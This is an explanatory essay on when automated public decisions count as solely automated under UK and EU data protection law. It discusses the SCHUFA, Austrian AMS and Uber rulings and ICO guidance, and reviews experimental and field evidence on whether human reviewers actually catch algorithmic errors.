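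According to *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025), slides by the lawyer David Wagner for NEGZ, a German e-government centre, a statute in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein lets people object free of charge to certain decisions that an authority delegates to AI. A human must then review the decision within a month. If the objection succeeds, the law treats the original decision as if the authority had never issued it to the person, and a human must make a new one.

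In the UK, an organisation must answer a request without undue delay and within one month, or three months with an extension. It must explain any extension to the person within the first month. A council that took three weeks over an emergency housing case, while the family lost its home, would have met the one-month limit but could still have breached the duty to avoid undue delay.

The ICO also wants organisations to monitor the results of these reviews. If reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system may have a fault that also affects people who never complained.

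Applicants have a weaker right where a caseworker was meaningfully involved. Shoosmiths points out that anyone can object when a public authority uses their data for a public task, and the authority must then stop using it unless it has compelling legitimate grounds. Somebody has to consider the objection, but they may look only at the council's general practice of scoring people and never reconsider the refusal.

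### Symbolic review in the Uber and Ola cases

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers, several from the UK, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that specialists on its risk team had reviewed the suspected fraud, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

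The Court of Appeal found, on the evidence before it, that human involvement in the deactivations was little more than symbolic. It therefore held that these were solely automated decisions and that the drivers had a right to information about the logic behind them. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers' work.

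Uber had a team of reviewers, but this was not enough because the company could not show that they had done anything substantial in these drivers' cases. This is the practical reason for the ICO's advice on records. A council that can produce only a staff list and a procedure manual would have a similar problem.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A score may fall under Article 22 even when a human makes a real decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, concerned a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

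The woman asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The judges considered the three conditions in Article 22 in turn. They held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. The calculation was automated, which met the second condition. The third, a significant effect, depended on how the bank acted on the score, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it was itself a solely automated decision with a significant effect.

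The main reason for this reading was to prevent a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by calling its score a preparatory step. The applicant then could not get an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which generally didn't know how the score worked.

In the same judgment, the CJEU held that any law authorising such scoring must contain safeguards that include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision.

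The Court didn't say how heavily a decision must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Reliance is clearly sufficient if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, but probably not if a lender treats the score as one of ten considerations. The Court also left open what happens when one organisation both calculates and uses the score. A council that does both can explain its own formula, so there is no gap in the information, but it could still try to avoid Article 22 by describing the score as mere preparation for the decision.

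The UK test in Article 22A depends mainly on what the reviewer did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much the score counted. A conscientious loan officer could read every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The UK requirement to consider the extent of profiling brings the two tests closer, though SCHUFA is only persuasive authority in UK courts.

### The Austrian jobseeker system

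Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied the ruling to a system used within a single public body. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) concerned AMAS, the public employment service's (AMS) jobseeker algorithm, which also featured in Schmude and colleagues' focus groups. AMAS used ten factors, including age, gender, education, health impairments, care responsibilities and previous career, to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work.

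A person's group affected what help they could get. People in the low group could get 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. AMS planned to make its advisers use the system from January 2021, but Austria's data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020.

The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, lifted the ban that December because internal guidelines gave advisers the final say. The authority had objected that consultations had become shorter, so advisers might routinely adopt the computer's value. The court replied that whether AMS made its staff follow the rules was a separate question.

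The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It held that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, because the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers would not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave those other factors.

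On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS a second time, in case W256 2235360-1. It held that the advisers' role was substantive and that AMAS was therefore not a prohibited automated decision. PPC Land describes the safeguards that persuaded it:

- Advisers had to interview the jobseeker before assessing their chances, discuss the result with them and document any disagreement.
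- Training covered what the system left out, such as motivation, debt, housing and detailed qualifications. (It recorded education on only three levels.)
- Advisers could correct the computer's value, and were even obliged to do so when their own assessment differed. The system could not then overwrite the correction.
- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.
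- AMS monitored the corrections, so that it could step in if advisers accepted values routinely.
- Each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

The interview is probably the most important of these because it can give an adviser a good reason to disagree with the system, such as a jobseeker's new qualification. An adviser who sees only the system's ten factors has little basis for disagreeing. The monitoring matters too because it addresses the authority's original worry about routine acceptance. NEGZ adds that AMS trained its advisers to treat the score as a second opinion.

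The weak point of the Austrian ruling is that the court could know little about actual use, because AMS had only run a pilot. The court relied partly on finding "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its reviewers had done enough. The Austrian court was more willing to assume that instructions and controls would work, although the data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendations. Experiments can test whether training prevents this.

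Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The victory had little practical value for AMS because, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, it had already had to delete the system's data and the project is over.

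### When software filters the cases first

Suppose the council receives 1,000 requests. Its software rejects the 600 that score under 30, and caseworkers review the other 400 in full and accept 250. The caseworkers do everything the ICO asks, but no human looks at the files of 600 of the 750 people refused.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified five difficulties in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. The housing example shows the first, that an organisation can have adequate human input in general and still automate the decision for some people. The second is determining which stage counts as the decision, which could be the score, the filter or the caseworker's choice at the end.

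The third difficulty concerns significance. Binns and Veale ask whether a potential effect is enough or the actual effect matters. For example, if software puts a family in the slow queue and the council still helps them in time, the sorting could have seriously affected the family but didn't. The ICO has since said that an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can reliably separate the people who will experience a significant effect from those who won't.

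Fourth, an early automated step can rule out results that a human might have chosen later. If the council offers five kinds of support but the software shows the caseworker only two, the caseworker can choose freely between those two but can't consider the other three. Finally, concentrating on the last step draws attention away from the earlier steps. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

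SCHUFA resolved part of this two years later, because an early stage can now count as a decision in its own right. It did not resolve the harder cases, in which software influences a human's choice without determining it. Palmiotto (2024) studies public decisions on migration and asylum in *When Is a Decision Automated?* and argues that the legal definitions fit such systems badly, because many of them assist officials rather than replace them.

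On the ICO's reading, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human doesn't make an automated decision. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. For the same reason, a filter that removes requests from outside the council's area might not make an automated decision. The filter at 30 points probably does, even though a human chose the number, because the score it relies on evaluates the applicant's circumstances.

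### What the ICO found among employers

The best evidence of how well organisations apply these rules comes from recruitment. Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* reports that on 31 March 2026 the ICO published a study of more than 30 employers. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* gives as its key finding that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

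The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers generally described their tools as decision support, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates themselves. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' results or answers.

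In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a thorough review, but that doesn't show that the red candidates did.

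The case also shows the limits of training. The manager knew the rule and had access to the answers, but only needed to find a good candidate to make a hire, and so had little reason to spend time on the red ones.

According to the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, employers were also not putting the required safeguards in place, probably because their mistake about involvement led them to believe the rules did not apply. Two employers offered a human review of recruitment decisions, but only as a general way to handle disputes. Another knew that its chatbot interviews led to solely automated decisions and told candidates by email that they could ask for human intervention, but it had no process for handling those requests.

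Almost all employers said that rejected candidates rarely challenged a decision. The ICO couldn't tell why from its evidence. Candidates may have been satisfied, but many had received too little information to know there was anything to challenge.

The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers fell into each category, and it words its findings cautiously ("likely", "suggests"). The study also doesn't show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO cites a survey in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely, but the survey is by Zinc, a background-checking company that sells to recruiters. Still, the employers clearly overestimated their managers' involvement, which is unsurprising because they had a legal reason to believe that their managers were involved.

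The ICO now lets employers either make sure that a human is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Some participants at its roundtable pointed out that an employer who isn't sure whether its decisions count as automated won't put the safeguards in place.

The finding may also matter for councils. According to Shoosmiths, the ICO had no concerns in 2023 about automated decisions on benefits and housing allocation, largely because it found none made without human involvement. Most employers in the recruitment study would also have said that a human was involved.

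### Dutch, Californian and AI Act standards

Other rules on human review overlap with the ICO's criteria but have different purposes. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on meaningful intervention, published for consultation in 2025, is the closest to a practical manual. It covers the reviewer, the design of the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. It also addresses conditions that can undermine a review even when the reviewer has formal authority, such as time pressure or an interface that hides relevant information. Under this approach, a council that gave caseworkers two minutes per file would have trouble defending the arrangement, even if the caseworkers had formal authority.

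California has put a definition into binding regulations under its consumer privacy law. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the main requirements from 1 January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology does not count as doing so if a human knows how to interpret and use its output, reviews and analyses that output with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

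This definition condenses the ICO's list. Its most useful part is the reference to other information, because a reviewer who studies only the score clearly does not meet it. The law covers businesses, so the definition does not apply to a public housing office.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Shoosmiths' summary, reviewers must be able to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators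 postponed these duties, along with other rules, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

| | ICO's draft | California | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To determine whether the UK's special rules apply | To determine whether the state's rules on automated decisions apply | To make high-risk systems safe to oversee |
| Who must comply | Controllers, including public authorities | Businesses | Mainly providers, with related duties for deployers |
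| What the reviewer needs | Influence, authority, training and the relevant data | Understanding, authority and analysis of the output and other relevant information | The ability to understand, question, override and stop the system |
| Does an unused override button suffice? | No | No | It may satisfy part of the design duty |

The last row shows why complying with Article 14 doesn't settle whether a decision is solely automated under data protection law. A supplier could build a screen that shows the source of every input, warns about automation bias and has a large override button. If the caseworker confirms every refusal without reading the screen, the supplier may have complied with Article 14, but the council's decisions are still solely automated.

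### Three versions of the housing office

In the first version, a caseworker receives a list of 60 scores each morning with "Confirm" already selected. She may open any file and change any result, but usually confirms the whole list in a few minutes. She has authority and perhaps training, and she acts at the right time. But she doesn't assess the decisions or consider the data behind them, so the refusals are solely automated under the ICO's criteria. Her review would also fail California's test if it applied.

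In the UK this arrangement can be lawful if the council provides the Article 22C safeguards. The council would have the same duties if the computer sent the letters without the caseworker's click, so it could have her review the cases that people challenge instead. An EU council would still need a law authorising the scheme.

If the caseworker occasionally notices something odd, opens a file and phones the family, that decision has meaningful human involvement, but the other 59 still don't. Unless the council keeps good records, it won't be able to tell later which decisions had it, so it would be safer to give everyone the safeguards.

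In the second version, a caseworker opens every file before the council sends a letter. He compares the application form with the housing records, phones the applicant if they conflict, and writes down his reasons. He can award support to someone who scores 32. This meets all five of the ICO's criteria, so the UK's special rules don't apply. An applicant whose child is missing from the records loses the right to demand human intervention but is much less likely to need it.

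Suppose caseworkers at a council in the EU still refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who score under 40. The banks in SCHUFA similarly refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The figure alone can't show whether caseworkers follow the score or reach the same result independently. The council would also need to show what else they considered, how much weight they gave it and what happened in the three cases where they disagreed with the score. Interviews, notes and monitoring of the kind AMS planned would help, but records of real cases would help more.

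In the third version, the computer immediately awards support to everyone who scores 40 or more, and a caseworker fully reviews every proposed refusal. This is the reverse of the recruitment case, because here the people with low scores get human review. The refusals fall outside the special rules because they have meaningful human involvement. The awards are solely automated, and the ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect, just like refusing one, so the council must give successful applicants the safeguards.

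Few people will contest an award, but the safeguards are still useful. A family might receive support because its file lists a child who has moved out, and later be told to repay the money. In the EU, Article 22, read literally, would require a law authorising the council's automatic awards, even though this version protects refused applicants better than the first. A legislature could reasonably authorise the awards while requiring a human to review every refusal.

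The third version also depends on the order of events. If the council sends the refusal first and a caseworker reads the file a week later, even a careful review is too late to count as involvement. The review counts as intervention only if the applicant asked for it.

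## Do human reviewers correct the system's errors?

A caseworker can meet all five of the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement and still miss an error, or overturn a refusal that was right. The criteria describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but only experiments and case records can show whether reviewers make decisions more accurate, and policymakers rarely cite either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee these systems. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen relied on staff discretion, and seven required "meaningful" oversight. Green argued that none of these approaches is supported by good evidence, because people are generally bad at judging when a system is wrong.

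Much of the research is about whether a system's advice helps people decide, but an organisation that relies on reviewers as a safeguard needs to know whether the reviewers improve on the system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that people with AI advice can do better than people without it and still fail to beat the AI alone. If they do worse than the AI alone, their review has made the results worse, even though the advice helped them.

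### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers then check every case. They remove errors by correcting some of the 500 wrong decisions, and add errors by overturning some of the 9,500 correct ones. The table compares two teams of reviewers.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 30% | 60% |
| Errors corrected | 150 | 300 |
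| Share of correct results wrongly overturned | 2% | 1% |
| New errors | 190 | 95 |
| Errors left | 350 + 190 = 540 | 200 + 95 = 295 |
| Results changed | 150 + 190 = 340 | 300 + 95 = 395 |
| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.95% |

Team A's overrides cause a net increase of 40 errors and Team B's a net reduction of 205, although the two teams' override rates barely differ. Even two teams with an override rate of exactly 3.4% could have very different results. If the system made 500 errors, a team that corrected 300 and added 40 would leave 240, while one that corrected 30 and added 310 would leave 780.

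Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and w is the share of correct results they wrongly overturn. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct results for every wrong one, so c must be more than 19 times w. Team A falls short of this, with c at 15 times w, and Team B exceeds it, with c at 60 times w.

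This gets harder as systems improve. If the system made only 100 errors, Team A would leave 70 of them uncorrected and add 198, increasing the total by 168. If it made 2,000, the same team would leave 1,400 and add 160, reducing the total by 440. Reviewers who reduce the errors of a poor system can therefore increase those of a good one. These figures also assume that reviewers stay equally alert as errors become rarer, which is optimistic, since people who hardly ever see an error tend to stop looking for one.

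The calculation also gives every error equal weight, although a wrongful refusal can lead to a family losing its home and a wrongful award costs the council some money. The council might reasonably keep Team A if most of the team's 150 corrections reversed wrongful refusals and most of its 190 new errors gave support to people who had narrowly failed to qualify. The council would have to count the two kinds of error separately to find out.

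### Deference and distrust

According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by confirming a refusal that rests on a false record. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people who have seen a system make a mistake stop following it even where it is more accurate than they are.

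Whether experiments find automation bias depends a good deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks, such as predicting reoffending, in which they had no stake or knowledge. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Online workers who want to finish as many tasks as possible have a strong incentive to accept the system's answers without checking them.

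The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A council should expect a similar effect if its software lets reviewers accept a refusal with one click but requires a written justification for every override.

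Experts can also accept wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of 25%, an important threshold. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but that figure understates the risk, because experts could make this mistake only when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

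Green cites evidence of both deference and distrust outside the laboratory. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done after release, so it is hard to say how many of those detentions were mistakes. But the difference in treatment at the same score is a bad sign, and it occurred even though the judges had as much authority to disagree as a regulator could ask for.

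In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that separate automation bias from selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

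In the first experiment, 605 citizens followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 citizens, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, shortly before the experiment, had made these officials unusually alert to discrimination.

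Participants in these studies deferred to a computer no more than to a person, but they may still have handled the conflicting evidence poorly. An overall catch rate can't reveal selective adherence, because a team that catches 60% of errors might catch 80% of those affecting one group and 40% of those affecting another.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a model has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

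For a time, a software fault fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the original and corrected scores with staff decisions on 11,802 referrals. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked only because the score was wrong.

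Staff were better at correcting errors when the score on screen was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, more than half of those whose score should have been higher went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had good reasons to investigate them.

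Neither result is a catch rate like those in the table. The "correct" score is only what the model would have predicted from the right inputs, and that prediction could itself be wrong about a family. Staff still investigated most of the families the system had wrongly marked, but they clearly didn't follow the score blindly, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could still find the facts when one of the model's inputs was wrongly set to zero. They had also learned to decide cases before the tool existed, and someone who joined later may never have had that practice.

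Access to other facts probably explains much of the difference between Allegheny and the less encouraging experiments. A reviewer with only the same facts as the system has to predict better than it does to correct its errors, and organisations usually buy these systems because they predict better than people. A caseworker who phones the applicant and hears about a second child can correct an error without being better at prediction than the system.

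### Biased recommendations

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers notice when a system discriminates. They first recorded how well 500 people did at sums and how much money those people repaid in a trust game, then trained two systems on the results. They designed the "generic" system only for accuracy, and it ended up favouring men and Germans. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality.

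The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of these people. Human resources staff chose whom to hire for the sums, and bank staff chose whom to lend to. They had advice from one of the systems or no advice. Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. They also rated the two as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

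Blind deference can't explain this, because participants chose the applicant that the system recommended most strongly only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bank staff with the generic system picked applicants who repaid 109.8 points on a loan of 100. Staff without advice got 109.1, no better than choosing at random. Always following the generic system would have yielded 119.8.

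Even this weak influence affected who was chosen. Without advice, participants slightly favoured women. The generic system offset that preference, and among male participants it produced a bias against women. It also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair system reduced the gender bias but did not change German participants' preference for Germans. Participants who used the generic system therefore got almost none of the benefit of its accuracy but still picked up some of its bias.

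The task was artificial, and professional experience does little to help someone guess which of two strangers is faster at arithmetic. Still, the 13 participants the researchers interviewed described problems found in real offices. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The 528 participants in a University of Washington experiment were much more compliant. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press account, reports that they chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions to control how racially biased they were. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no suggestions or neutral ones, but favoured the same group as a biased AI up to 90% of the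 time. The equal qualifications may explain the difference from the European result. If four candidates look equally good, following the AI seems to have no downside, and no single choice looks wrong.

### Advice from language models

Most of the evidence Green reviewed concerns risk scores and older classifiers. Those findings are probably still relevant where a caseworker sees a number on a screen, as in the housing office, because they are mainly about people. Advice from a language model differs in two ways, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). It comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it uses the same voice on every subject, which gives non-specialists few clues about where it is weak.

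Doctors have taken part in many of the trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several, including an early one by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors have had years to get used to such tools, so these figures no longer describe current practice.

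In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with newer AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. However, doctors using the AI still weren't reliably better than the AI alone, so it remains unclear what the doctors add.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% when they could consult a language model. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right. When the model was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in the other 35.4% of cases.

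People can learn how far to trust a model if someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got immediate feedback adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice within a few rounds. Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often late or missing. A caseworker rarely finds out that a refusal was wrong, because most families who should have had support don't come back to say so.

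Reviewers can also miss relevant facts if a language model prepares the file for them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help caseworkers trace themes through a case, but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A reviewer who checks a model's recommendation against a model's summary may never see the note that contradicts both, and would then lack the advantage that staff in Allegheny had.

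### Do explanations help reviewers?

The ICO expects reviewers to understand a system's logic, but attempts to improve their work by showing them explanations have mostly been disappointing. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had no basis in how the system worked. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on professionals such as doctors and social workers and concluded that explanation techniques are rarely effective in practice.

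In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 69.9% of correct advice without written explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not make people better at spotting bad advice. They did make people more accurate overall, apparently by making them more willing to follow advice that was mostly correct.

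As an illustration, these rates can be applied to the system with 500 errors in 10,000 cases, although participants in the experiment were doing a different task. Without explanations, reviewers would catch 200 errors but wrongly reject 30.1% of the 9,500 correct results, leaving about 3,160 errors. With explanations, they would leave about 2,725. A supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations prevent over 400 errors, even though reviewers would still leave more than five times as many errors as the system makes by itself.

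Explanations also offer little protection when a model is systematically wrong. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if they also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The difference was not statistically significant.

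Citations, which seem easier to check, had a large effect in the study of 46 physicians. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer from the model 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. On these figures, citations prevent more errors than they cause only if the model is right in more than about 57% of the cases where it and the physician disagree and one of them is right. The numbers are rough because few of the 736 responses involved such disagreements, and the questions that came with citations may have differed in other ways.

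According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the whole task. Long written justifications tend not to make checking that easy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises research in which people believed plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. A dated entry for the number of children is a good explanation for the housing caseworker, who can find out with a phone call if it is wrong. Three paragraphs on why the family's circumstances don't meet the threshold are harder to check and more persuasive.

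Even a list of inputs carries some risk. The Allegheny tool showed staff only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but that staff might also have trusted the list and stopped looking at the original records. The housing screen should therefore make it easy to open the record behind each entry.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes cognitive forcing, such as asking people for a decision before showing them the system's, and is better supported by research. But in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A council that chooses software by asking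 caseworkers which version they prefer may well reject the most effective one.

### How to measure review

Organisations tend to think their checks are thorough. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% said they do so to a significant extent. Such answers are weak evidence of what people actually do, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants.

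Planting errors measures reviewers' catch rate directly. The council takes files whose right answer it has already established, introduces a mistake such as a missing child into what the system shows, and mixes the files into the queue. A block stops any letters about these files from going out. Airports test X-ray screeners in the same way, by projecting images of weapons into scans of real bags. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 22% and 40%. If they catch 6 of 20, it could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, a range too wide to be much use. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since anyone would notice an obvious mistake such as a rent share of 440%.

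The council also needs to know how often reviewers overturn correct results. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% directly would take thousands of files, but the council can re-examine a sample of overrides instead. In Team A, 190 of 340 overrides (56%) were wrong, compared with 95 of 395 (24%) in Team B. A sample of 100 overrides from each team would be enough to detect this difference.

If the caseworker records a judgement before the score appears, the council can see how often the score changes that judgement, and in which direction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that good reviewers have to follow the system when that helps and trust themselves when it doesn't. The pathology experiment recorded the experts' first estimates, so it could count changes in both directions. Recording a judgement first also tends to reduce over-reliance,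 so if a council does this only for an annual audit, the results will make its reviewers' ordinary work look better than it is.

To avoid that problem, a second caseworker can decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the score or the first decision. Suppose reviewers who see the score refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who fall below the threshold. If the blind caseworkers also refuse about 97, the score probably isn't causing the refusals. If they refuse only 80, it probably is, though the blind caseworkers could be the ones who are wrong. Someone has to establish the facts where the two decisions differ, perhaps by visiting the family.

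Time per case is the easiest measure to collect because the software can log it. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a 30-page file hasn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the file, because it may have been left open while they did something else.

Successful challenges reveal errors that got past the reviewers, but only those that someone noticed and contested. If 40 of 100 challenged refusals are wrong, the error rate among unchallenged refusals could be far lower. Even if nobody challenges a refusal, there could be hundreds of errors. The council should also reopen a random sample of unchallenged refusals. Whoever does this should look at the evidence before seeing the original score, or they may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

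EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This would give caseworkers some of the feedback they normally lack.

### Should organisations have to prove that oversight works?

Green argues that agencies should not assume people can oversee algorithms, and proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decision-making. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

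Green's reason is partly that ineffective review itself does harm. It makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and it lets managers and suppliers blame the reviewer, who had no say in the design. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

This is hard to dispute for error correction. Even if Team A's members are conscientious, well trained and have full authority, the council would still be worse off for relying on them, and nobody could know that without measuring. Green's evidence predates current language models, but the newer experiments don't suggest that reviewers have become reliable at catching errors.

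One reply is that reviewers have other uses besides catching errors. They can use discretion, as when a caseworker helps a family whose landlord has changed the locks, a fact the formula ignores. They can be named as the person who answers for the decision, and they can give the applicant a hearing. In most of the experiments, reviewers are scored against a known right answer. That scoring would not measure these benefits, and it could even count a justified exception as an error.

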